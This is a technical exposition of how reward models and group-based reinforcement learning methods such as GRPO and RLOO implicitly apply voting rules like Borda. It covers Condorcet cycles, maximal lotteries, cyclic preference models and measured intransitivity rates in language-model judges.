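# Intransitive reward models and the voting rules implicit in group-based reinforcement learning

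## Reward models, group-based reinforcement learning and voting rules

A large language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, some kind of judge scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the responses that scored well. Researchers call this model the policy because, for each prompt $x$, it defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible responses $y$. When the scores come from people's judgments, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

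People disagree about which responses are good, and automated judges disagree with each other and with themselves. Any procedure that combines their judgments into one training signal has to resolve these disagreements. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into one collective decision, have worked on this problem for more than two centuries, mostly by studying voting rules. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work that applies the theory to language models. Its starting point is that fitting one reward to conflicting labels is already preference aggregation, even though practitioners usually describe it as statistical estimation.

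### From comparisons to a judge

In most human feedback, a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, which is far easier than writing down what makes a response good. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) describes the standard pipeline. Developers fine-tune the model on example responses, fit a reward model to a set of comparisons, and then run reinforcement learning against that reward model.

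A scalar reward model is a learned function $r(x,y)$ that gives each response to a prompt one number. Fitting it requires some link between numbers and comparisons, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

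The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the sum of $-\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)$ over all comparisons, where $y^+$ is the response the rater picked and $y^-$ is the one they rejected.

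A scalar reward model gives each response to a prompt a single number, so its ranking cannot be cyclic. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. The Bradley–Terry formula also determines how often A must beat C. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. The formula multiplies these odds, so A must beat C at 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 0.69, whatever raters chose when they compared A with C directly.

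A pairwise preference model drops that constraint. It takes two responses and returns the probability that the first is better. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest starting with a language model that is given a prompt and two answers and asked which it prefers, then training it further on human comparisons. They assume that swapping the answers gives the complementary probability, $P(y \succ y') = 1 - P(y' \succ y)$, but the model's preference between A and C does not have to follow from its preferences between A and B and between B and C. It can therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) represents pairwise preferences as a weighted graph with responses as nodes, which can keep non-transitive structure that a single score per response loses.

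There is a less obvious difference too. A lone score is an implicit comparison with the pool of responses in the training data, and Munos and colleagues show that changing the pool can change the fitted rewards. An ideal pairwise model has no such dependence, since its output for $y$ and $y'$ is simply the share of people who prefer $y$. (With limited data a real one will still be better on the kinds of response it has seen, as they concede.)

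Many current systems score responses directly instead of comparing them. For mathematics, a short program can check the final answer and return 1 or 0. For open-ended text, developers often prompt a language model to judge the response. One baseline in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) uses a fixed judge model that reads the prompt, the response and a reference answer, then grades the response from 1 to 10. These scores are also scalar rewards, and the training algorithm handles them in the same way.

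### Training the policy, and the KL penalty

Given a scalar reward, the classical objective for each prompt is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the policy matches the reference and grows as the two differ more, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is there because a learned reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on. Ahmadian and colleagues note that without it the policy's text loses coherence.

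If the policy can be any distribution over responses, the best one is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a reward lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^4$, or about 55. Small errors in a fitted ranking can therefore cause large shifts in what the model writes.

A pairwise preference model scores a response only against an opponent, so training against one requires choosing where the opponents come from. The natural substitute for the reward is the win rate, $\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \nu}[P(y \succ y' \mid x)]$, which is the probability that $y$ beats an opponent drawn from a comparison distribution $\nu$. This distribution can be a fixed set of responses or the current policy. If it is the current policy, the opponents change during training and the problem becomes a game (game-theoretic training is discussed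 later).

The KL penalty has become less common. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that many adaptations of RLHF code to reasoning tasks turn it off entirely. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the penalty is unnecessary when a program checks the answers, because the program stays accurate however far the policy drifts. But researchers have also dropped the penalty for tasks without checkable answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) covers training runs that use a rubric to reward responses to medical prompts, with no effective KL penalty. Without that penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point or limits the effect of whatever rule the reward implements.

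### Group advantages

The algorithms at issue here all update the policy along the same kind of gradient. For one prompt they sample $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ from the current policy (the group), compute rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, and move the policy in the direction

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i \,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

Training makes response $y_i$ more likely if its weight $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Using the raw reward as the weight is noisy because every response to an easy prompt scores high, so all of them would become more likely. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the policy's typical reward on that prompt, removes much of the noise. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline.

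*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the second network and uses the group's own mean reward $\bar r$. It then divides by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} (r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

Liu and colleagues objected to the division. A prompt on which nearly every response succeeds, or nearly every one fails, has a small $s$, and dividing by it gives that prompt extra weight in training for no principled reason. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), drops the denominator, along with a separate division by response length that had favoured long wrong answers:

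$$A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = r_i - \bar r$$

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language-model training, compares each response with the mean of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

RLOO leaves a response's own reward out of its baseline, which makes the baseline independent of that response and keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. The resulting advantage is a multiple of the Dr. GRPO advantage, $A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = \frac{K}{K-1} A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}}$. The factor is the same for every response in every group of size $K$, so a change of learning rate compensates for it.

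Suppose a judge grades four responses 9, 3, 3 and 1 out of 10. The mean is 4. The squared deviations are 25, 1, 1 and 9, which average 9, so $s = 3$.

| Reward | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.67 | 5 | 6.67 |
| 3 | −0.33 | −1 | −1.33 |
| 3 | −0.33 | −1 | −1.33 |
| 1 | −1 | −3 | −4 |

Each column is a multiple of the others, and all of them keep the order of the rewards. If the response that scored 9 is replaced with another that scores 1, the group becomes 3, 3, 1, 1, with a mean of 2 and an $s$ of 1. The GRPO advantage of the two responses that scored 3 then rises from −0.33 to +1, so training reinforces them instead of suppressing them, although their scores have not changed. *SetGRPO* (2026) makes the general point that the rewards of the entire group jointly determine each response's coefficient, because the responses share a centre and a scale. If all the rewards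 are equal, every advantage is zero (by convention for GRPO, where the formula gives 0/0) and the model learns nothing from the group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, points out this blind spot.

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses per question, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* uses 8, and the baseline in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* uses 4. Methods also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. Canonical GRPO adds it to the loss, outside the advantage, whereas RLOO subtracts it from the reward before computing the advantage. When RLOO uses a penalty, it therefore compares responses by the judge's score minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

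Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, rewrite the numerator of the GRPO advantage in a way that brings out the connection with voting:

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} (r_i - r_j)$$

A response's advantage is its average margin over all the responses in its group, including itself. For the response that scored 9, this is $(0 + 6 + 6 + 8)/4 = 5$, as before. The group works like a small round-robin tournament, and similar schemes have a long history in elections.

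### Who the voters are

Human raters are the most literal voters. For a given prompt, $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of the rater population that prefers $y$ to $y'$. A Bradley–Terry fit treats a 60–40 split as noise around one shared scale of quality, but the split may reflect real disagreement between two groups of perfectly consistent raters.

A single automated judge can also provide all the votes. If a language model compares the same pair of responses twenty times, with some randomness in its sampling or with the order of the responses alternated, it may favour one of them fourteen times. The resulting 0.7 has the same mathematical role as a 70% majority. Its meaning differs, because overruling the minority here discards one judge's inconsistent answers rather than the preferences of human raters.

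Scoring criteria can also act as voters. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, a language model scores each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion of a rubric, and a weighted average of the rescaled scores is the main part of the GRPO reward. The medical rubrics in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* give positive weights to things a response should contain and negative weights to things it should not. Each criterion ranks the responses, as a voter would, and its weight corresponds to a number of votes. The developer writes this rule down explicitly as a weighted sum, though group normalization is a further step applied afterward.

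### Four terms and a running example

For a given prompt and a finite set of responses, the Borda score of a response is its average win rate against responses drawn from a fixed comparison distribution. In an election with $m$ candidates, the Borda rule gives a candidate $m-1$ points for each ballot that ranks it first, $m-2$ for each that ranks it second, and so on down to 0. Ranking candidates by total points is the same as ranking them by average win rate against the other candidates.

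A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote. There may be no such response, because majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater's preferences are consistent. If three raters rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution $p$ over responses that no other distribution beats more than half the time:

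$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p,\; y' \sim q}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every distribution } q$$

Pairs of identical responses count as ties, worth one half. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a distribution exists for any finite set of responses, even when the preferences form a cycle. In the three-rater cycle, it gives each response a probability of one third. If there is a Condorcet winner, it puts all the probability on that response. A lottery is a sensible target for a language model because the model is itself a distribution over responses.

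These notions can conflict even on simple data. Suppose 60% of raters rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third. We call this the 60/40 example and return to it throughout. A beats each of B and C with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 1 because both groups rank B above C.

| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
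| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Each Borda score here is an average over the other two responses. Counting each response as tied with itself would change the scores to 0.57, 0.63 and 0.30 but not their order. Borda picks B, but A beats both other responses, so A is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery always chooses it.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) present the same case in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, with five people choosing among colours. They find the Borda outcome counterintuitive because three of the five have A's counterpart as their favourite. One defence of the outcome is that nobody ranks B last, whereas 40% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that rewards broad acceptability over narrow majorities, though they also report the classic complaint that it favours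 bland options. B may well be the better response for some prompts, but developers ought to decide deliberately when it is, and ordinary training gives them no obvious point at which to do so.

A Bradley–Terry reward model, given enough comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs, ranks responses by Borda score (as proved later), so it ranks B first. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO all preserve the order of the rewards, so they give B a larger advantage than A whenever both appear in the same group. Training toward the maximal lottery on the same comparisons would lead to A. In both cases, the developer's choices of loss function, source of opponents and normalization determine which voting rule the training scheme applies when judgments conflict, although the developer never picked a rule directly.

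## What a cyclic preference is and where cycles come from

Pairwise preference models, majorities of raters, and language models prompted to judge pairs can all have cyclic preferences, but a scalar reward model cannot, at least on a single prompt.

### Noisy verdicts and majority cycles

A circle of verdicts is weak evidence of a cyclic preference if the judge compared each pair only once. For example, a judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly might prefer A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.6 and A to C with probability 0.69. Its single verdicts will be A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31, or about 0.11, and they will form the opposite circle equally often. About 22% of such triples therefore look cyclic, although the judge has a consistent ranking. For three equally good responses, 25% do. Repeating each comparison and taking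 the majority removes these circles, but it doesn't remove a Condorcet cycle, in which the probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A all exceed one half.

Preferences can also be inconsistent without forming a cycle. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Bradley–Terry always satisfies this condition, but the 60/40 example violates it, because A beats B 60% of the time and B always beats C, yet A beats C only 60% of the time. The example has no cycle, so violations of this condition can't be counted as cycles. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) estimates that more than 70% of triples of professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II violate a similar condition. In these triples, one player does at least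 as well against a second as against a third, yet the second is favoured to beat the third. The estimate comes from a model fitted to game results, and StarCraft II is full of counter-strategies, so it is a poor guide to how often preferences between written responses violate the condition.

### When a scalar reward can match the majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, worked out exactly when a scalar reward is possible. (This is a different Liu from the one behind Dr. GRPO.) They say that a reward $r$ captures a preference if

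$$P(y \succ y') > \tfrac{1}{2} \;\Rightarrow\; r(y) > r(y')$$

for every pair of responses. The reward only has to put each pair in the right order and need not reproduce the size of the majority. Their theorem, which assumes that no pair is exactly tied, states that such a reward exists if and only if the responses contain no Condorcet cycle.

If the preferences contain a cycle, no assignment of rewards can match them, because rewards cannot decrease all the way around a cycle. If there is no cycle, some response loses to no other. Otherwise, we could keep moving from each response to one that beats it, and with finitely many responses we would eventually return to one already visited, completing a cycle. We can therefore construct the rewards by giving the unbeaten response the highest reward, removing it, and repeating with the rest.

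Checking for cycles of three is enough to tell whether any cycle exists. In a longer cycle that starts A over B over C, either C beats A, and those three form a cycle, or A beats C, and dropping B leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but training may not find it. The 60/40 example has no cycle, yet a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to evenly spread comparisons still ranks B above A.

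### Cycles among many responses

Liu and colleagues also asked how likely a cycle becomes as responses multiply. In their simplest setting, each of $m \ge 3$ raters independently draws a ranking of $n$ responses, with all rankings equally likely. They prove that

$$\Pr(\text{some Condorcet cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. A rough calculation shows why the probability rises so fast. Three raters can rank three responses in $6^3 = 216$ combinations, and 12 of these produce a cycle, or 5.6%. A group of 8 responses contains two separate triples, each with its own independent chance, so the probability of a cycle is at least 11%. A group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, contains 21 separate triples, which raises the minimum to 70%.

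The theorem also covers the Luce model, which is more realistic than assuming that raters rank responses uniformly at random. In this model, each response has a positive weight. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The bound still holds if all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, but its constants then depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

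Under the Luce model, the probability that a rater places $y_i$ above $y_j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$, where the $\lambda$s are the weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population's preferences have no cycle. If A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1, then across the population A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time. A panel of three raters drawn from this population still produces a cycle one time in thirty, but a panel of thousands almost never would. The theorem describes what happens when a few raters judge many responses, and it is not evidence that the preferences of a large population are cyclic. The paper's conclusion that reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences is too strong if "human preferences" means those of the population.

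The weights are also confined to a fixed range, so as $n$ grows, many pairs of responses become nearly tied. That may be realistic for a group sampled from one policy, whose responses can be very similar. The independence assumption is harder to defend. Real raters share standards, which makes cycles rarer, but they also divide into groups with different preferences, which can produce cycles that more data won't remove. Ordinary preference data also doesn't consist of full rankings by a fixed panel.

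A group of responses can contain a cycle and still have a best response. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth, the Condorcet winner, beats all of them. But they show that, under the same assumptions, a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of responses $n$ grows. With three raters, its probability falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

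### Disagreement, criteria and near-ties

The three-rater cycle described earlier comes entirely from disagreement among the raters. Such a cycle needs at least three camps, none of them a majority, because a camp with more than half the raters decides every pairwise vote. This is why the 60/40 example could not contain a cycle. When Liu and colleagues randomly drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the draws were cyclic. Real populations may not resemble random draws, so this figure doesn't measure how often they are cyclic.

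A single judge can also produce a cycle by comparing responses on several criteria. Suppose it scores three responses as follows and, in each pair, prefers the one that scores higher on more criteria.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The criteria have taken the place of the three raters. A judge that added up the scores would give each response 6 and report a three-way tie, so the cycle comes from counting wins and ignoring their size. (Other ways to combine criteria come up later.)

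*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found such cycles in language models' results on MMLU, an exam-style test with 57 subjects. It compared models in pairs, treating three metrics at a time, such as accuracy, running time and output length, as voters. It left out a metric's vote when the two models scored nearly the same on it. The search tried every set of three from a list of six metrics and found at least one cycle of models in 51 of the 57 subjects. Since one cycle from any set was enough to count a subject, the result shows that cycles are easy to find, but it doesn't show that most comparisons are cyclic.

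Near-ties can also cause cycles. A judge may prefer the more accurate of two responses, but go by style when their accuracy scores differ by a point or less. If A, B and C score 9, 8 and 7 for accuracy and 1, 2 and 3 for style, the judge prefers B to A and C to B on style, but A to C on accuracy. The psychologist Amos Tversky described human choices of this kind in 1969.

Near-ties also let irrelevant features decide the outcome. According to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), a language model that reads two responses in one input treats the two positions differently, and its output remains highly asymmetric even when the order is shuffled during training. If two responses are almost equally good, their positions may decide which one the model prefers. Cycles with such narrow margins are hard to confirm, since distinguishing a true rate of 0.51 from an even split takes roughly 10,000 comparisons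 of that one pair. They also matter less, because whichever response the policy settles on loses only slightly more than half the time to the response that beats it.

### Several orderings inside one language model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that a language model is inconsistent because it switches between several orderings, each consistent in itself. The researchers gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit (from the Moral Machine survey), which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, under four wordings of the prompt, with the two items in both orders and labelled with random letters.

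The paper tested consistency using strong stochastic transitivity. For each model and task, it measured the average shortfall from this condition, then simulated 1,000 datasets from a judge with a single noisy ordering to see how large a shortfall noise alone would produce. The models' shortfalls were almost always larger than the simulated ones, even when wording and order were held fixed. As the 60/40 example showed, such violations don't imply cycles, but the paper gives at least one apparent cycle. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

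The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of comparisons that ordering $k$ decides, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in that ordering, and $\alpha_k$ is the fraction of choices made by coin flip. The effective number of orderings on the Moral Machine task ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.57 for the human respondents. An ordering that spared children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of human choices, one that spared lawful, high-status people for 26%, and a third ordering for 15%.

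On factual questions, extra orderings seem to reflect confusion instead of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. (Denver is the 19th largest US city.)

The mixture generally predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the clearest advantage on the Moral Machine and half-life tasks. This is good evidence that one ordering is too few, but multiple orderings don't explain every case. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had an excess shortfall of 0.077, but the mixture found only one ordering. DeepSeek-R1 14B had a much smaller excess, 0.021, and the mixture found about four. OLMo's inconsistency there therefore doesn't come from switching between orderings that this method can detect. Chawla and colleagues also concede that correlated noise could look like extra orderings and that nothing outside the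 fit has confirmed that the orderings are real.

### Scores that can represent a cycle

A judge that reads both responses together can represent a cycle, but comparing all pairs in a group of $K$ takes on the order of $K^2$ runs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced the General Preference Model (GPM), which reads each response once and turns it into a vector. In the simplest version the vector has two coordinates, and the score for $y_i$ over $y_j$ is

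$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = \lambda\,(v_{i1}v_{j2} - v_{i2}v_{j1}), \qquad P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(y_i \succ y_j)}}$$

Swapping the responses flips the sign of the score (the expression is skew-symmetric), so the order of presentation cannot matter. If the vectors have length 1, the score equals $\lambda \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$, where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are their angles, so each response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. If A, B and C are at 0°, 120° and 240° and $\lambda = 0.8$, each beats the next with probability two thirds, as in the three-rater cycle.

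Without the length restriction, vectors of the form $(r, 1)$ give $s = \lambda(r_i - r_j)$, which is the Bradley–Terry score. The full model sums the scores from several such planes, each with a $\lambda$ that depends on the prompt. With enough planes, it can represent any pattern of pairwise scores over a finite set of responses.

To test this, the researchers built four cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated separately for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. GPM predicted every test comparison correctly in all four, while Bradley–Terry models got between 50% and 62.9% right. A scalar model can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the highest score it could reach was 66.7%.

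### Splitting a preference into two parts

Real preferences presumably mix an overall ranking with some cyclic structure. The standard way to separate them is to convert each pairwise probability to a log-odds score and define a response's strength as its average score against every response in the set, counting 0 against itself. Differences in strength form the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that this split is unique and that the two parts are orthogonal on the log-odds scale. In the following example, the strengths of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1.

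| | Score | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The cyclic part is not zero, but A still beats C, so there is no cycle. A cycle would appear only if the cyclic part exceeded 2. Singh and Davidov (2026) note in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that, in general, intransitivity occurs when the cyclic component dominates the transitive one. A poor Bradley–Terry fit is therefore not enough to establish a cycle.

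Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, built this split into a preference model. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary reward difference to a GPM score:

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = r(y_i) - r(y_j) + v_i^\top W v_j, \qquad W^\top = -W$$

Huang and colleagues were motivated by a weakness of GPM. With a single plane, GPM cannot represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it, because the members would all have to lie within half a turn of the winner and so could not form a cycle. HRC can represent this by giving the winner a large enough reward. Huang and colleagues also claim that GPM has this problem with any fixed number of planes, but their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance, and their own two-plane construction can represent the same kind of cycle.

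One experiment added a fourth, dominant response to cyclic triples from UltraFeedback. HRC and a two-plane GPM both learned to pick out the dominant response first, which raised their accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. HRC completed the first stage faster and finished more accurate. A one-plane GPM never learned the cycle.

In practice, the two parts are not fully separate. The second term is purely cyclic only if the response vectors average to zero. In one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51), so the second term also contained some of the ranking.

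In all these synthetic tests, the researchers chose which criterion decided each pair and selected triples for which the resulting preferences formed a cycle. The cycles did not come from anyone's overall judgments of the responses. The tests show that GPM and HRC can learn a cycle from data that contain one, but ordinary preference data may contain very few. Many datasets have one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, and a single pair cannot form a cycle.

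Results on less contrived data are mixed. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, GPM raised average accuracy from 74.85% to 82.29% with a small base model, but only from 90.56% to 91.90% with a larger one. When Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of model afresh and used the harder RewardBench 2, the larger Bradley–Terry model scored 70.10%, GPM 70.08% at best and HRC 70.95%. They highlight HRC's lead on questions with several equally valid answers, 74.51% against 73.53%, a difference of one prompt out of 102.

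*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain from using GPM scores as the reward in GRPO-style training. The length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 56.51% with this method and 41.92% with a Bradley–Terry reward. But the method also normalizes each plane separately and adjusts the planes' weights during training, so the gain may have nothing to do with cycles.

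## How often learned judges produce cycles

### Cycles from random mistakes

Since even a judge with a consistent ranking produces some cycles by chance, any measured rate needs a baseline. Suppose the correct order of three responses is A, B, C, and the judge gets each pair right with probability $p$, independently of the other pairs. It can produce a cycle in two ways. It may get A against B and B against C right but A against C wrong, with probability $p^2(1-p)$, or it may get only A against C right, with probability $p(1-p)^2$. The other six combinations of verdicts are all rankings, so the chance of a cycle is

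$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

The chance that comparisons among three responses form a cycle is 25% for coin flips, 9% if the judge gets each comparison right with probability $p = 0.9$, and about 1% at $p = 0.99$. A measured rate of 3% is therefore no more than we'd expect from a judge that gets 97% of comparisons right.

The formula is only a rough guide, because A against C is usually the easiest of the three pairs. If the judge gets neighbouring pairs right 90% of the time but A against C right 99% of the time, the cycle rate is 1.8% instead of 9%. A low rate also doesn't mean the judge is accurate, since a judge that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle.

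### Rates for three responses

Measured rates are mostly well below 25%. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models judge responses from UltraFeedback, varying the order of presentation. The 8-billion-parameter model preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of samples, and the 70-billion-parameter model did so in 7.6%. Random error rates of about 12% and 8% per comparison alone would produce these figures.

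Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found lower rates. Their four judges (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1) compared summaries of 30 news articles, eight per article, on coherence, factual consistency, fluency or relevance. The judges compared every pair three times. Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion.

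In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at where the inconsistency comes from. They used the 805 instructions of the AlpacaEval benchmark and chose sets of three models with large or small gaps in performance. GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-3.5-Turbo compared each pair of responses four times, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. They treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, then counted every violation of transitivity, including cases such as A over B, B over C, and A tied with C. They repeated the count without the tie band, which leaves essentially only cycles. The table gives both rates as a percentage of instructions.

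| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 4.0 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Large, small | 6.0 | 1.2 | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| Small, large | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.9 | 1.9 |
| Small, small | 8.5 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were most common among models of similar quality. Among all sets of three from a pool of 20 models, violations of transitivity were also most common where the performance gaps were smallest.

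The treatment of ties matters even more. Three comparisons that can each end in a win, a loss or a tie have 27 possible outcomes, of which 14 are inconsistent but only two are cycles. Without the tie band, GPT-3.5-Turbo's intransitivity rate falls from over 20% to 2% or less, so very little of its apparent intransitivity consists of cycles. Xu and colleagues suspect that the low rate reflects fixed biases rather than good judgment. When the model can't tell which response is better, a bias toward longer responses, for example, would still give a consistent ranking.

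### From triples to groups

The rate of cycles per triple is a poor guide on its own to how often a group of responses contains a cycle, because the number of triples grows roughly with the cube of the group size. The probability that random verdicts contain a cycle also rises with group size. If a judge picks a winner in every pair, there are $2^{K(K-1)/2}$ possible sets of verdicts on $K$ responses, and all but the $K!$ that are rankings contain a cycle.

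| Responses | Triples | Groups with a cycle if all verdicts are coin flips | Average cycles per group at 1% per triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 4 | 62.5% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 10 | 88.3% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 56 | 99.98% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 120 | over 99.99% | 1.2 |
| 64 | 41,664 | over 99.99% | 417 |

The summary data show that a low rate of cycles per triple can still affect a large share of documents. When Llama 3.1 70B judged coherence, 0.8% of the study's 1,680 triples formed a cycle, which is 13 or 14 cycles. These were spread over 10 of the 30 articles (33%), with no more than two in any article. Across all judges and criteria, the share of articles with at least one cycle ranged from 33% to 67%.

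Cycles can also cluster in a few articles. Mistral Small had about 69 cycles on coherence, in half of the articles, and 17 came from a single article. Coin flips would produce 14 on average among eight summaries, so the judge's verdicts on that article were no more orderly than guesses. Gupta and Kumar describe this concentration as evidence against random noise, but it is also what we'd expect if some articles have summaries that are harder to tell apart. The fluency results fit this second explanation too, since nearly all the summaries in this dataset are fluent, and fluency had the most affected articles for three of the four judges (tied with relevance for one).

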